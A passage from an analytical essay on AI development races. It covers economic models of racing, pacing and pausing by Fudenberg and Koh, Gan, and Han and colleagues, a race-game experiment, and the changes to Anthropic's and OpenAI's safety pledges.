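Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), models two firms that can watch and respond to each other. Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger comes only from pushing the most advanced technology further, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and the profits continue.

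A firm that expects its rival to stay where it is will keep advancing as long as its proportional profit growth exceeds the current risk of losing those profits. In one example, two tied firms can each increase their profits at a rate of 0.8 by advancing, while the risk starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If they can observe each other perfectly, they stop after at most about 3.5 units of time. Doubling either the initial risk or its growth rate halves this limit. If the risk never grows, the limit is zero when the risk is above 0.8 and infinite when it is below. A firm whose rival had never advanced would stop after about 1.9 units, because it would have less market share left to win.

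In this model, one firm's progress either strengthens the other's incentive to advance or leaves it unchanged. If one firm stops early, the other may continue, but not past the limit of 3.5.

This good result depends on how quickly a firm notices that its rival has stopped. In an example with constant risk, if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its plan on its own. Each firm expects that if it stopped, its rival would take too long to respond, so both keep racing and disaster is certain. If the news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

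Faster news about a rival can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, both firms can still stop at a moment they both expect, since waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, waiting for proof becomes attractive, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Below about 0.6 units, a firm can risk stopping first because a sensible rival will soon follow. An agency that speeds up monitoring could therefore raise the risk of disaster before lowering it.

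Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms choose any speed and resume after a pause. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, more slowly than a firm racing at full speed, and a disaster is possible only while the most advanced system is ahead of safety knowledge. If firms pause while ahead, the danger lasts until safety knowledge catches up. The paper compares racing with pacing, in which equally advanced firms move only as fast as safety knowledge does.

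The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. There are two cutoffs:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety cannot sustain pacing.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
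- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two firms that are level would each be worth 0.40 if they paced together forever and 0.345 if they raced, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing is worth 0.340 instead of 0.345, so it does slightly better to keep racing.

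Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm can build new systems in secret for a period L before it deploys them, it can race without being caught and gain a lead of L(1 − g). In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if L is short enough. The limit is about 0.6 units of time in the example above, assuming the danger is the same at any distance ahead of safety. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short L is. If the danger is high enough, firms can sustain pacing however long L is, although both firms racing is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

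Armstrong and colleagues found that more information raises the danger, which seems to contradict the case for inside evaluators. But the teams in their model can use information only to work out how much safety they need to sacrifice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can also use it to catch a rival that stops cooperating, and the risk of being caught discourages cheating. An evaluator's report might serve both purposes, and whether it raised or lowered the danger would depend on whether the developers had any cooperation to enforce.

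The models also differ on the effect of safety research, for a similar reason. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the safe speed can now grow faster and has less to gain by racing. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, safety progress can lead states to use a version they had avoided. Whether a safety breakthrough helps or harms depends partly on whether it gives developers a safe way to keep advancing or only makes a dangerous option tolerable.

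Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's models can be used to test the fear that a less careful developer will take the lead, because in both the danger depends on how advanced the leading system is, whoever owns it, so c is in effect 1. Their papers explain why a lone pause might be wasted or might hurt the company. The claim that a lone pause makes the world more dangerous needs the further assumption that the developers who take over are more careless or respond by more than filling the gap.

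### Anthropic's pledge and the calls to slow down

Anthropic's original policy was, at least implicitly, a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. People disagree about whether that meant pausing even if rivals continued. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* conceded that an early description of such commitments did not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an exception for when others continued.

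Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping the pledge in February 2026. In its announcement, the company said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down.

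Most of this argument would hold even if r were zero, since a rival could overtake a paused Anthropic without speeding up. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much more dangerous the new leader would be. Anthropic feared that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but the new leader would presumably be the next in line, which need not be the most careless. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind took the lead with precautions close to Anthropic's, the case against pausing would be much weaker.

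The old policy may also have prompted a helpful response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits it with getting OpenAI and DeepMind to write safety frameworks, an idea that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then turned into law. This is what we would expect if commitments are complements. But thezvi also reports that the policy produced no agreement about how risky particular models are, and that government action has been painfully slow. It is also hard to know how many of these frameworks and laws would have appeared without the policy.

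Company leaders have since moved towards supporting a joint slowdown. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men because their answers fit a race in which each firm would stop if the others did. The answers don't show what either firm would do if only one rival stopped.

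By September, Amodei was calling for the industry to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In an open letter that summer, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits by keeping competitors out, whether or not it improved safety.

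Anthropic then went further than a call by delaying its next model, as Lotz reported on November 30. The delay suggests that the company thinks holding back alone is sometimes worthwhile, even though it had dropped its pledge. These positions are compatible because a delay of a month or two gives rivals little time to buy computing power or hire staff, so r may be close to zero over that period and larger over a year. A company can also limit its potential losses by ending a short delay if nobody follows, as Geoffrey Irving proposes for unilateral pauses.

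These episodes don't give a reliable estimate of r. A chief executive can easily endorse a slowdown while the company keeps training at full speed. Rivals may also slow down for the same reasons as the first company, such as an accident that alarmed everyone, and this would look like a response even if they ignored each other. A rival that releases a new model a month after a competitor's pause may seem not to have responded, but it probably trained the model before the pause began.

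A better estimate would compare rivals' training runs, purchases of computing power and hiring with their plans before the pause. Companies keep most of this private, so outsiders mainly see releases, which come months after the decisions that matter. Even with good data on r, nobody would know c, because it depends on how likely each company's systems are to cause a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The episodes do show that responses include imitation, public support and demands for regulation as well as competitors pressing ahead, so an argument that considers only competitors pressing ahead is incomplete.

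### Does rivalry set AI apart?

Rivals' responses pass the first test because they can make a beneficial action harmful, not just less beneficial. In the models, this happens with openness, faster monitoring, safer technology and help for a laggard. The conditions are narrower for restraint, which backfires only if rivals are more dangerous than the lab or more than replace what it gave up.

Rivalry does less well on the second test, since it also shapes arms races and almost every market. In an ordinary market, a careless firm usually harms mainly itself and its customers, whereas a careless AI developer that takes the lead endangers everyone, including its careful rivals, which gives them a reason to keep racing. But nuclear weapons also endanger everyone, and the physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere went ahead partly for fear of a German bomb.

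A few developers lead the field, so one company's decision can change what the others do, and the size of the response depends on a few executives and officials. In other industries, economists can often use years of data on prices and sales to estimate how much of a firm's lost output its competitors replace. For AI there are only a few recent episodes to study, and most of the relevant decisions are secret, so opinions about r and c can change a lot on little evidence. That makes reversals likely for actions whose benefits depend on how rivals respond, such as pausing, publishing safety methods and sharing information about progress. It explains much less about reversals over safety projects that no rival would notice.

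## Races in which one side's gain is another's loss

A zero-sum race, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, cannot by itself explain why arguments in AI strategy reverse, though people sometimes blame it for the confusion. Suppose a government gives one of two developers cheap electricity, making that developer more likely to win. Its supporters call this good, and its rival's supporters call it equally bad. If both groups learn that electricity matters more or less than they thought, the size of the effect changes but not its direction, so neither has a reason to change its verdict unless its loyalties change.

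Most people who work on AI strategy care who wins because of what the winner would do with the technology. Suppose the world is better off by m if the more careful of two developers wins, and an action moves a share d of the chance of winning from developer B to developer A. If p is the probability that A is the more careful one, the expected value of the action is

d · m · (2p − 1)

The action's value changes sign at p = 0.5, where p is the probability that A is more careful. Someone who is 55 percent sure that A is more careful should support the action. If an accident at A lowers that figure to 45 percent, they should oppose the action just as strongly. The action only changes who is likely to win, so it has no other benefit to offset the lower probability.

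### A contest that everybody can lose

A disaster that harms both sides can also reverse the sign, even if the evaluator keeps supporting the same side. Suppose the winner of a race gains 10 and the loser loses 10. Developers that move equally fast each win half the time, and a fast developer beats a careful one three times in four. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average results for A and B.

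| What the developers do | Contest alone | Chance of disaster | If a disaster costs each of them 40 | If a disaster costs each of them 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0, 0 | 0% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A is fast, B is careful | +5, −5 | 10% | +1, −9 | −1, −11 |
| Both are fast | 0, 0 | 20% | −8, −8 | −12, −12 |

In the contest alone, A does 5 better by being fast whatever B does, and a rule that slows both developers benefits neither. If a disaster would lower each developer's payoff by 40, A still does better by being fast, but only by 1. B faces the same choice, so both go fast, and a rule that slows both would leave each 8 better off. If a disaster would lower each payoff by 60, A does better by being careful whatever B does.

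Someone who cares only about A should therefore favour speed if they think A would lose less than 50 in a disaster, and caution if they think A would lose more, whatever their opinion of B. The race is near-zero-sum because the developers compete for the prize but both want to avoid the disaster.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this reasoning to the United States and China. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" describes a zero-sum contest. The three reply that the rival might win the race, the race might set off a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. Even an American who wants only an American victory has reason to fear all three outcomes. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American rush to build it could provoke the race it is meant to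 win. If they are wrong about China's intentions, that last argument is much weaker, but the danger of losing control remains.

Developers who face the same danger may not all want to slow down. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky rejected the common view that the AI race is a coordination problem, because too many of those involved genuinely want to race. A developer that considers a disaster very unlikely has little reason to join a slowdown, because slowing down together would not improve its position in the race.

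### How much the contest adds to the speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race of this kind numerically. The model uses the same equation for danger as *Agreements Have a Clock* and adds rivals. It covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. Three identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

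A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving first makes a lab more likely to win the prize but does not guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

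A lab deciding whether to take one more month compares the danger it would avoid with what it would lose by arriving later. If one rule bound all the labs, delay would not change their odds of winning the prize. They would lose only by receiving the profits later, a loss of 0.25 percent a month in the model. They would therefore accept a month's delay if it cut the cumulative danger by at least 0.25 percentage points.

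A lab that races alone needs a reduction of 8.3 points, for two reasons. First, each lab's research produces a third of the total danger, but the catastrophe would also destroy the other labs' businesses, and the lab ignores those losses. This effect, which Gan calls the hazard externality, raises the required reduction from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, because a month's delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize.

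With these numbers, the racing labs use half their computing power for capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profits, they would use 0.06 percent for capability research and take 69 months, with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan then asks how much of the gap between these two risks is due to the contest, and the answer depends on which cause is removed first. If the prize stops depending on speed, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger that its own research creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the last 39 percent of the gap. The two causes strengthen each other because a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates is more willing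 to chase the prize. The contest also matters less if racing is less dangerous.

| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if the contest goes second | 39% | 20% |
| Mean of these two figures | 65% | 44% |

One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve. The rivals' slowdown helps, since without it the risk would fall only to about 61 percent.

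However, it may not help. A lab whose odds of winning improve has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down, but its contest with the remaining rival is also closer, which is a reason to speed up. When three labs start level and one of them slows a little, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly three. Whether the others slow down or speed up therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured, although restraint still reduces the risk in every case Gan reports.

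Complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, and its owners would weigh the whole danger against the whole gain. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, omit some research and also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

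Gan's numbers are for a hypothetical scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs use half their computing power for capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to match. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other causes leave unexplained, so its large share of the extra speed partly results from this assumption. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or the racing risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces the assumed split.

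The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows month by month, which is why slowing down helps. Without that growth, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Because the labs are identical, the model can show that a race is dangerous but not whether it matters who wins.

### What players do when they fall behind

The players in Armstrong's and Gan's models calculate perfectly, but real people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a July 2026 study, recruited 471 people online to play a race game. Its main analysis covers 338 of them, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid slightly more. After five rounds, each further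 round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a £2 prize, which the players split if they were level.

A winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round would lose all earnings from the game with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Choosing it in half the rounds halved that risk. Players chose unsafe development in 64 percent of rounds in the 10 percent group and in about 56 percent in each of the other two.

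The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with roughly a one-third increase in the odds of an unsafe choice. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in another.

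When a player had just made an unsafe choice and the opponent a safe one, the estimate went the opposite way, with players who were ahead more likely to take risks. A simpler analysis, which assumed that race position had the same effect whatever the players had just chosen, also found players who were ahead slightly more likely to take risks. So the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. It gives better evidence that players copy each other, since the odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled in the round after the opponent made one. But this is also only a correlation, from a game with stakes of a few pounds.

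In the game, a setback also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas a disaster in the AI race could hurt both sides, which makes the race near-zero-sum rather than strictly zero-sum. Players who could have ruined both companies might have been more cautious, or might have taken the same risks because their opponent would share the harm.

### Founding a safety-minded developer

Someone worried about careless developers can start a more careful one. The new company might reach the front and make the leading systems safer. It also adds a racer, which can make everyone else hurry. Let f be the factor by which its entry raises the danger from any given winner, w the chance that it wins, and q its danger as a fraction of its rivals'. Entry changes the total risk by a factor of

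f · [1 − w(1 − q)]

Entry helps only if this is less than 1. If the newcomer wins a third of the time and is half as dangerous as its rivals, its entry helps as long as it makes the race less than 20 percent more dangerous. If the newcomer turns out to be as careless as the others, any increase in speed makes its entry harmful.

The formula assumes that the danger comes only from the winner. In Gan's model it comes from every lab, which makes the case for entry much weaker. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 75 percent with three, partly because a third competitor gives each of the others more reason to hurry. Even if the third lab were perfectly safe and kept pace with the others, Gan's figures imply a risk of about 60 percent, still more than with two labs. To reduce the risk, a careful newcomer would also have to take business from the others, give them better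 safety methods or persuade governments to restrain them.

The founders of OpenAI wanted to change who would win the race to develop AI. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a compilation of messages released in a lawsuit, includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". In a later exchange, two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", where AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create such a dictatorship, but they also objected to a company structure that would let Musk create one.

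DeepMind, which Google owned, seems to have responded quickly. Altman wrote that it was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the new project, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman was a competitor reporting what he had heard, and his account shows a contest over staff but not necessarily faster research.

Commenters on the emails disagree about the effect. One argues that Musk's support greatly intensified a race in which DeepMind had had no real competitor. Another suspects that Musk would have found some reason to build AI himself anyway. If so, the founders' choice affected when the competition began and what form it took more than whether it happened. Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, a second serious developer could still make it arrive sooner.

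OpenAI tried to limit this danger in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing and help if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also argued in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. In the formula, the promise would have kept f low in the last and most dangerous stage of the race, while being at the cutting edge kept w high.

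OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the promise as one way the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles no longer included it. OpenAI had also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out. Fortune (2026) reports that Professor Ebrahim of Tufts University sees this as evidence that the company is giving up safety for profit. The missing word is weak evidence, since a company can be careful without saying so in a tax form. The dropped promise matters more because it named something OpenAI would have to do, although the charter left the details to later agreements.

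Anthropic's founders gave a different reason for starting another AI company. The company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It concludes that safety researchers need access to the most advanced systems, and that an organisation building those systems has to put safety first. It also acknowledges that although safety-minded research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the leading ones.

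At first, Anthropic acted on both concerns. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research and released it only when the public state of the art had nearly caught up. It also generally kept its capability research private. Critics say that its leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would stay just behind the most advanced developers, and that it later released models it described as advancing the frontier. A developer may want to be near the front so that it can do research on advanced models, but it doesn't need to release them first to do that research.

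Anthropic's safety policy may also have prompted other companies and some legislators to act, a benefit the formula omits. A critic can reply that the company dropped the policy's central pledge under competitive pressure within three years. Both companies have now dropped promises that gave outsiders a reason to think q was low. This doesn't show that either is as careless as its rivals, but a donor or employee who judged them by their founding promises should now be less sure whether supporting them does more good than harm.

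The reasoning is also easy to repeat. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they distrusted Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk went on to start xAI. Each founder could believe that the new company would be more careful than the existing ones, but at most one company could be the most careful. Every new company adds to the competition, whoever is right. An outside supporter should probably discount a founder's estimate of q, since people who want to build the most important technology of their time have a motive to think they are the right ones to do it.

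### Safety work that slows only the careful

Some advocates of AI regulation argue that competition can make safety research harmful. Because new safeguards are voluntary, careful developers adopt them and reckless ones ignore them. The safeguards take computing power and time, and a failed test can mean retraining a model. The careful developers fall behind, attract less investment and have weaker AI to help them build the next system, so the gap grows. The more safeguards researchers invent, the more likely a reckless developer is to take the lead.

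Suppose a careful and a reckless developer each have a 50 percent chance of winning a race, with a 10 percent risk of disaster if the careful one wins and 30 percent if the reckless one does. The total risk is 20 percent. A new safeguard halves the careful developer's risk but also slows it down. The total risk falls if the careful developer's chance of winning stays above 40 percent and rises if it drops below that. If the safeguard cuts the careful developer's risk only to 8 percent, the threshold is about 45 percent. A safeguard with small benefits can therefore do net harm even if it only slightly lowers the careful developer's chance of winning.

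The argument is weakest in its claim that safety work slows developers down. In a 2023 document, Anthropic notes that safety methods such as RLHF are often commercially valuable too, and hopes this will encourage other developers to invest in them. Safeguards that customers want are not a burden. Some safeguards do cost money, and proponents of the argument point to the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But they also concede that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite their different approaches to safety, so any burden has not yet been large enough to push the careful companies out of contention.

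A careful developer can also refuse a safeguard that would make it lose the lead, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Such refusals limit both the harm and the benefit that research on these safeguards can bring.

Rules that bind every developer would remove the unequal burden, which is why the argument's supporters want more money for policy work. In Gan's model, if every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would race harder, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, but the risk would still fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Likewise, when safety research becomes more productive for all the labs, their extra speed cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain, which isn't enough to reverse it.

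For the same reason, Gan expects limited results from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord's controls and audits could lower the risk, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much by hurrying.

### Changing sides

The race produces sign reversals in two ways. A supporter of one developer can decide that the shared danger outweighs the prize, and someone without a fixed loyalty can change their mind about which developer is more careful. Both pass the first test, but only the second seems stronger in AI than elsewhere. Nuclear rivals also faced a disaster that both would suffer, but their strategists mostly worked for one government and kept supporting it whatever they learned about its caution.

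People who work on AI strategy often have no fixed side, at least among American companies. They can fund, join or advise any of several developers, and some have moved from one to another. Their choice depends largely on how careful they think each company is. They judge this mostly from promises, policies and the impressions of insiders, and companies have revised their promises within a few years. A person who joined OpenAI because of its charter could therefore come to regard the same work as harmful without a change in their values.

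This explains reversals about whom to fund, join or help to win. It explains fewer of the reversals about the contest between the United States and China, where most strategists favor one side and only the risk of a shared disaster gives them a reason to reconsider. It also explains little about arguments over safety methods that are cheap enough for every developer to use, since these methods hardly change who wins.

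## Combined effects on timelines and on the number of leading projects

A pause, an open release or a new company can change both when very capable AI arrives and how many projects are in the lead at that point. The value of changing one depends on the level of the other.

Suppose that a year's delay is worth +3 if two projects lead and −2 if six do. With two leaders, both might spend the year on safety research, and each can easily check on the other. With six, some would probably spend it closing the gap, and the race would be tighter when it resumed. If p is the probability that six projects lead, the expected value of the delay is

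3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

This is positive as long as p is below 60 percent, so someone who puts p at 55 percent should support the delay. If they then heard that another company had nearly caught up, they could raise p to 65 percent and oppose the delay, even if they had learned nothing new about safety research.

Many actions also change p. Suppose the four possible outcomes have these values:

| | Two projects lead | Six projects lead |
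|---|---|---|
| AI arrives on time | 0 | −4 |
| AI arrives a year later | +3 | −6 |

The leader now pauses, which delays AI by a year but also raises the probability of six leaders from 20 to 50 percent. The expected value falls from −0.8 to −1.5, so the pause does harm. Someone who studied the two effects separately would conclude the opposite. The delay alone, at the original 20 percent, raises the expected value by 2, and the extra crowding alone lowers it by 1.2, for a net gain of 0.8. This sum is wrong because it uses the delay's value at the old odds, but the pause makes the situation in which delay does harm 30 percentage points more likely.

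### When a delay reduces the danger

State hazard is danger that builds up for as long as a situation lasts, such as the chance each month that a system already in use escapes control. Step hazard is the danger of each move to a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows. Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Adding up the danger in the equation from *Agreements Have a Clock* over the whole path of development separates the two, with F again standing for capability and S for the stock of safety knowledge:

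total hazard = ∫ h(F) · e^(−S) dt + ∫ k(F) · e^(−S) dF

The first part, the state hazard, adds up over time. The second, the step hazard, adds up over capability, so it depends on how far the systems advance, not how fast. If S never grew, developing AI at half the speed would double the state hazard and leave the step hazard unchanged, so delay would only add danger. Delay lowers the step hazard only if safety research continues, so that developers know more when they take each step.

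Suppose a developer pauses for τ months while safety knowledge grows by σ a month. Let R be the total hazard that still lies ahead if there is no pause, and h the monthly hazard from the systems that already exist. The pause multiplies R by e^(−στ), which saves R(1 − e^(−στ)). Meanwhile the existing systems add a hazard of (h/σ)(1 − e^(−στ)), which grows more slowly as knowledge accumulates. The pause therefore reduces the total when

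σR > h

Dangers that safety research can't reduce, such as war or a natural pandemic, add a constant to the right-hand side. As research shrinks R, this constant eventually outweighs the gain, and the pause should end. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs safety progress against background danger in the same way.

Gan (2026) works through an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, again for an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a total hazard of 1.386. A lab that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger of later systems every 2.9 months, so σ is about 0.24. A one-month pause at the start for this research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 66 percent if the existing systems were harmless. The pause would reduce the total danger unless those systems had roughly a one in four chance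 of causing a catastrophe during that month. If safety research were a tenth as productive, a chance of about 3 percent would be enough to make the pause harmful. Gan stresses that nobody has measured this productivity.

The sign can also depend on when the pause comes. Late in development, h is larger because the systems are more dangerous, and R is smaller because fewer steps remain. Both changes weaken the case for pausing. But safety researchers may learn faster from stronger systems, which would raise σ.

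A long enough delay also changes the number of leading projects, because a rival can catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if the leading developers halted. Gan therefore asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on the monthly danger and a delay of no more than 12 months. Meeting the limit takes at least 17.2 months of pure safety research at the assumed productivity, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as assumed. Otherwise, the regulator has to accept more danger or let the rival catch up.

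### Computing power that piles up during a pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a pause in training during which hardware and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers use the accumulated computing power and ideas all at once, and this burst of progress may be riskier than steady growth. The world will also have had less experience living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until consumer hardware can run a dangerous model, and governments can no longer control who has one.

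Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A lab that pauses for a year and then devotes the usual share of its computing power to research has four times as much as before, so it resumes at twice its old speed. Development that would have taken 18 months without the pause then takes a little over 11, so the year-long pause delays completion by only about five months.

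In this calculation the stockpile cancels more than half of the delay, but it doesn't make the pause harmful. If the lab continues its safety research throughout, it reaches every level of capability having done five to twelve extra months of that research. The faster final stretch also shortens exposure to state hazard. The pause would be harmful only if speed itself were dangerous, for instance because people need time with one system to discover its faults before the next arrives. Gan's equation leaves this out, since its step hazard depends only on the distance covered.

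Gan also points out that a lab doesn't have to use the stockpile to go faster. After a year's pause, it can match its original pace using one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and put the rest into safety research. This answers the objection if a rule holds the lab to that pace. Without such a rule, a lab with close rivals would presumably use the chips to catch up.

The size of the stockpile is also uncertain, because a company that can't train larger models has less reason to buy chips but still needs them to serve customers. Limits on chips wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, which would keep reducing the cost of reaching a given capability. More groups could then afford to reach it, so a long pause might increase the number of leading projects even if no rival cheated.

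### Why the length of a race matters

Timelines can also change whether other actions help or harm. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model teams that either follow safety procedures or ignore them. Careful teams pay a cost in every round. Reckless teams avoid the cost and move s times as fast, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their winnings. The probability of disaster is r for a team that is always reckless. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first team to finish wins a large prize. Over time, teams tend to copy whichever behaviour earns more.

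In a short race, the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. If every team is reckless, the prize arrives s times as fast, but the winner keeps it only with probability 1 − r. So the teams as a group do better by being careful if r is greater than 1 − 1/s.

Individual teams need a higher risk than that to become careful. Against an opponent who is equally likely to be careful or reckless, a careful team shares the prize half the time and otherwise gets nothing. A reckless team wins outright half the time and otherwise shares. Caution pays better only if r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If recklessness makes a team 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent:

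| Risk of disaster from recklessness | What teams do in a short race | What regulation does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33 percent | They are reckless, and as a group they gain from it | Harm |
| 33 to 78 percent | They are reckless, although all would gain from caution | Good |
| Above 78 percent | They are careful anyway | Nothing |

In a long race, the benefits along the way matter more than the distant prize. With the values that Han and colleagues use, two careful teams each earn 1 per round after costs. Two reckless teams each earn 2 if nobody catches them, but lose it with probability r. The teams as a group therefore gain from recklessness if r is below about 50 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, a regulator should restrain teams in a short race, but Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in a long one. Two regulators who agree about the risk could therefore disagree about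 regulation because one expects advanced AI in five years and the other in fifty.

The number of teams also matters, mainly because it changes the upper threshold. With six teams, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 95 percent instead of 78, so a short race with many teams is much more likely to need regulation.

These thresholds would be far too high for a disaster that harmed the public. In the model, teams can lose at most their winnings, and welfare is their average payoff. Han and colleagues report the same results when a setback also harms other racers, but they leave out people outside the race. Including them would lower the risk at which regulation becomes worthwhile, and would presumably widen the range of races in which regulation helps.

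### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people now alive will live. Without it, he supposes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching at a risk x of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

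(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

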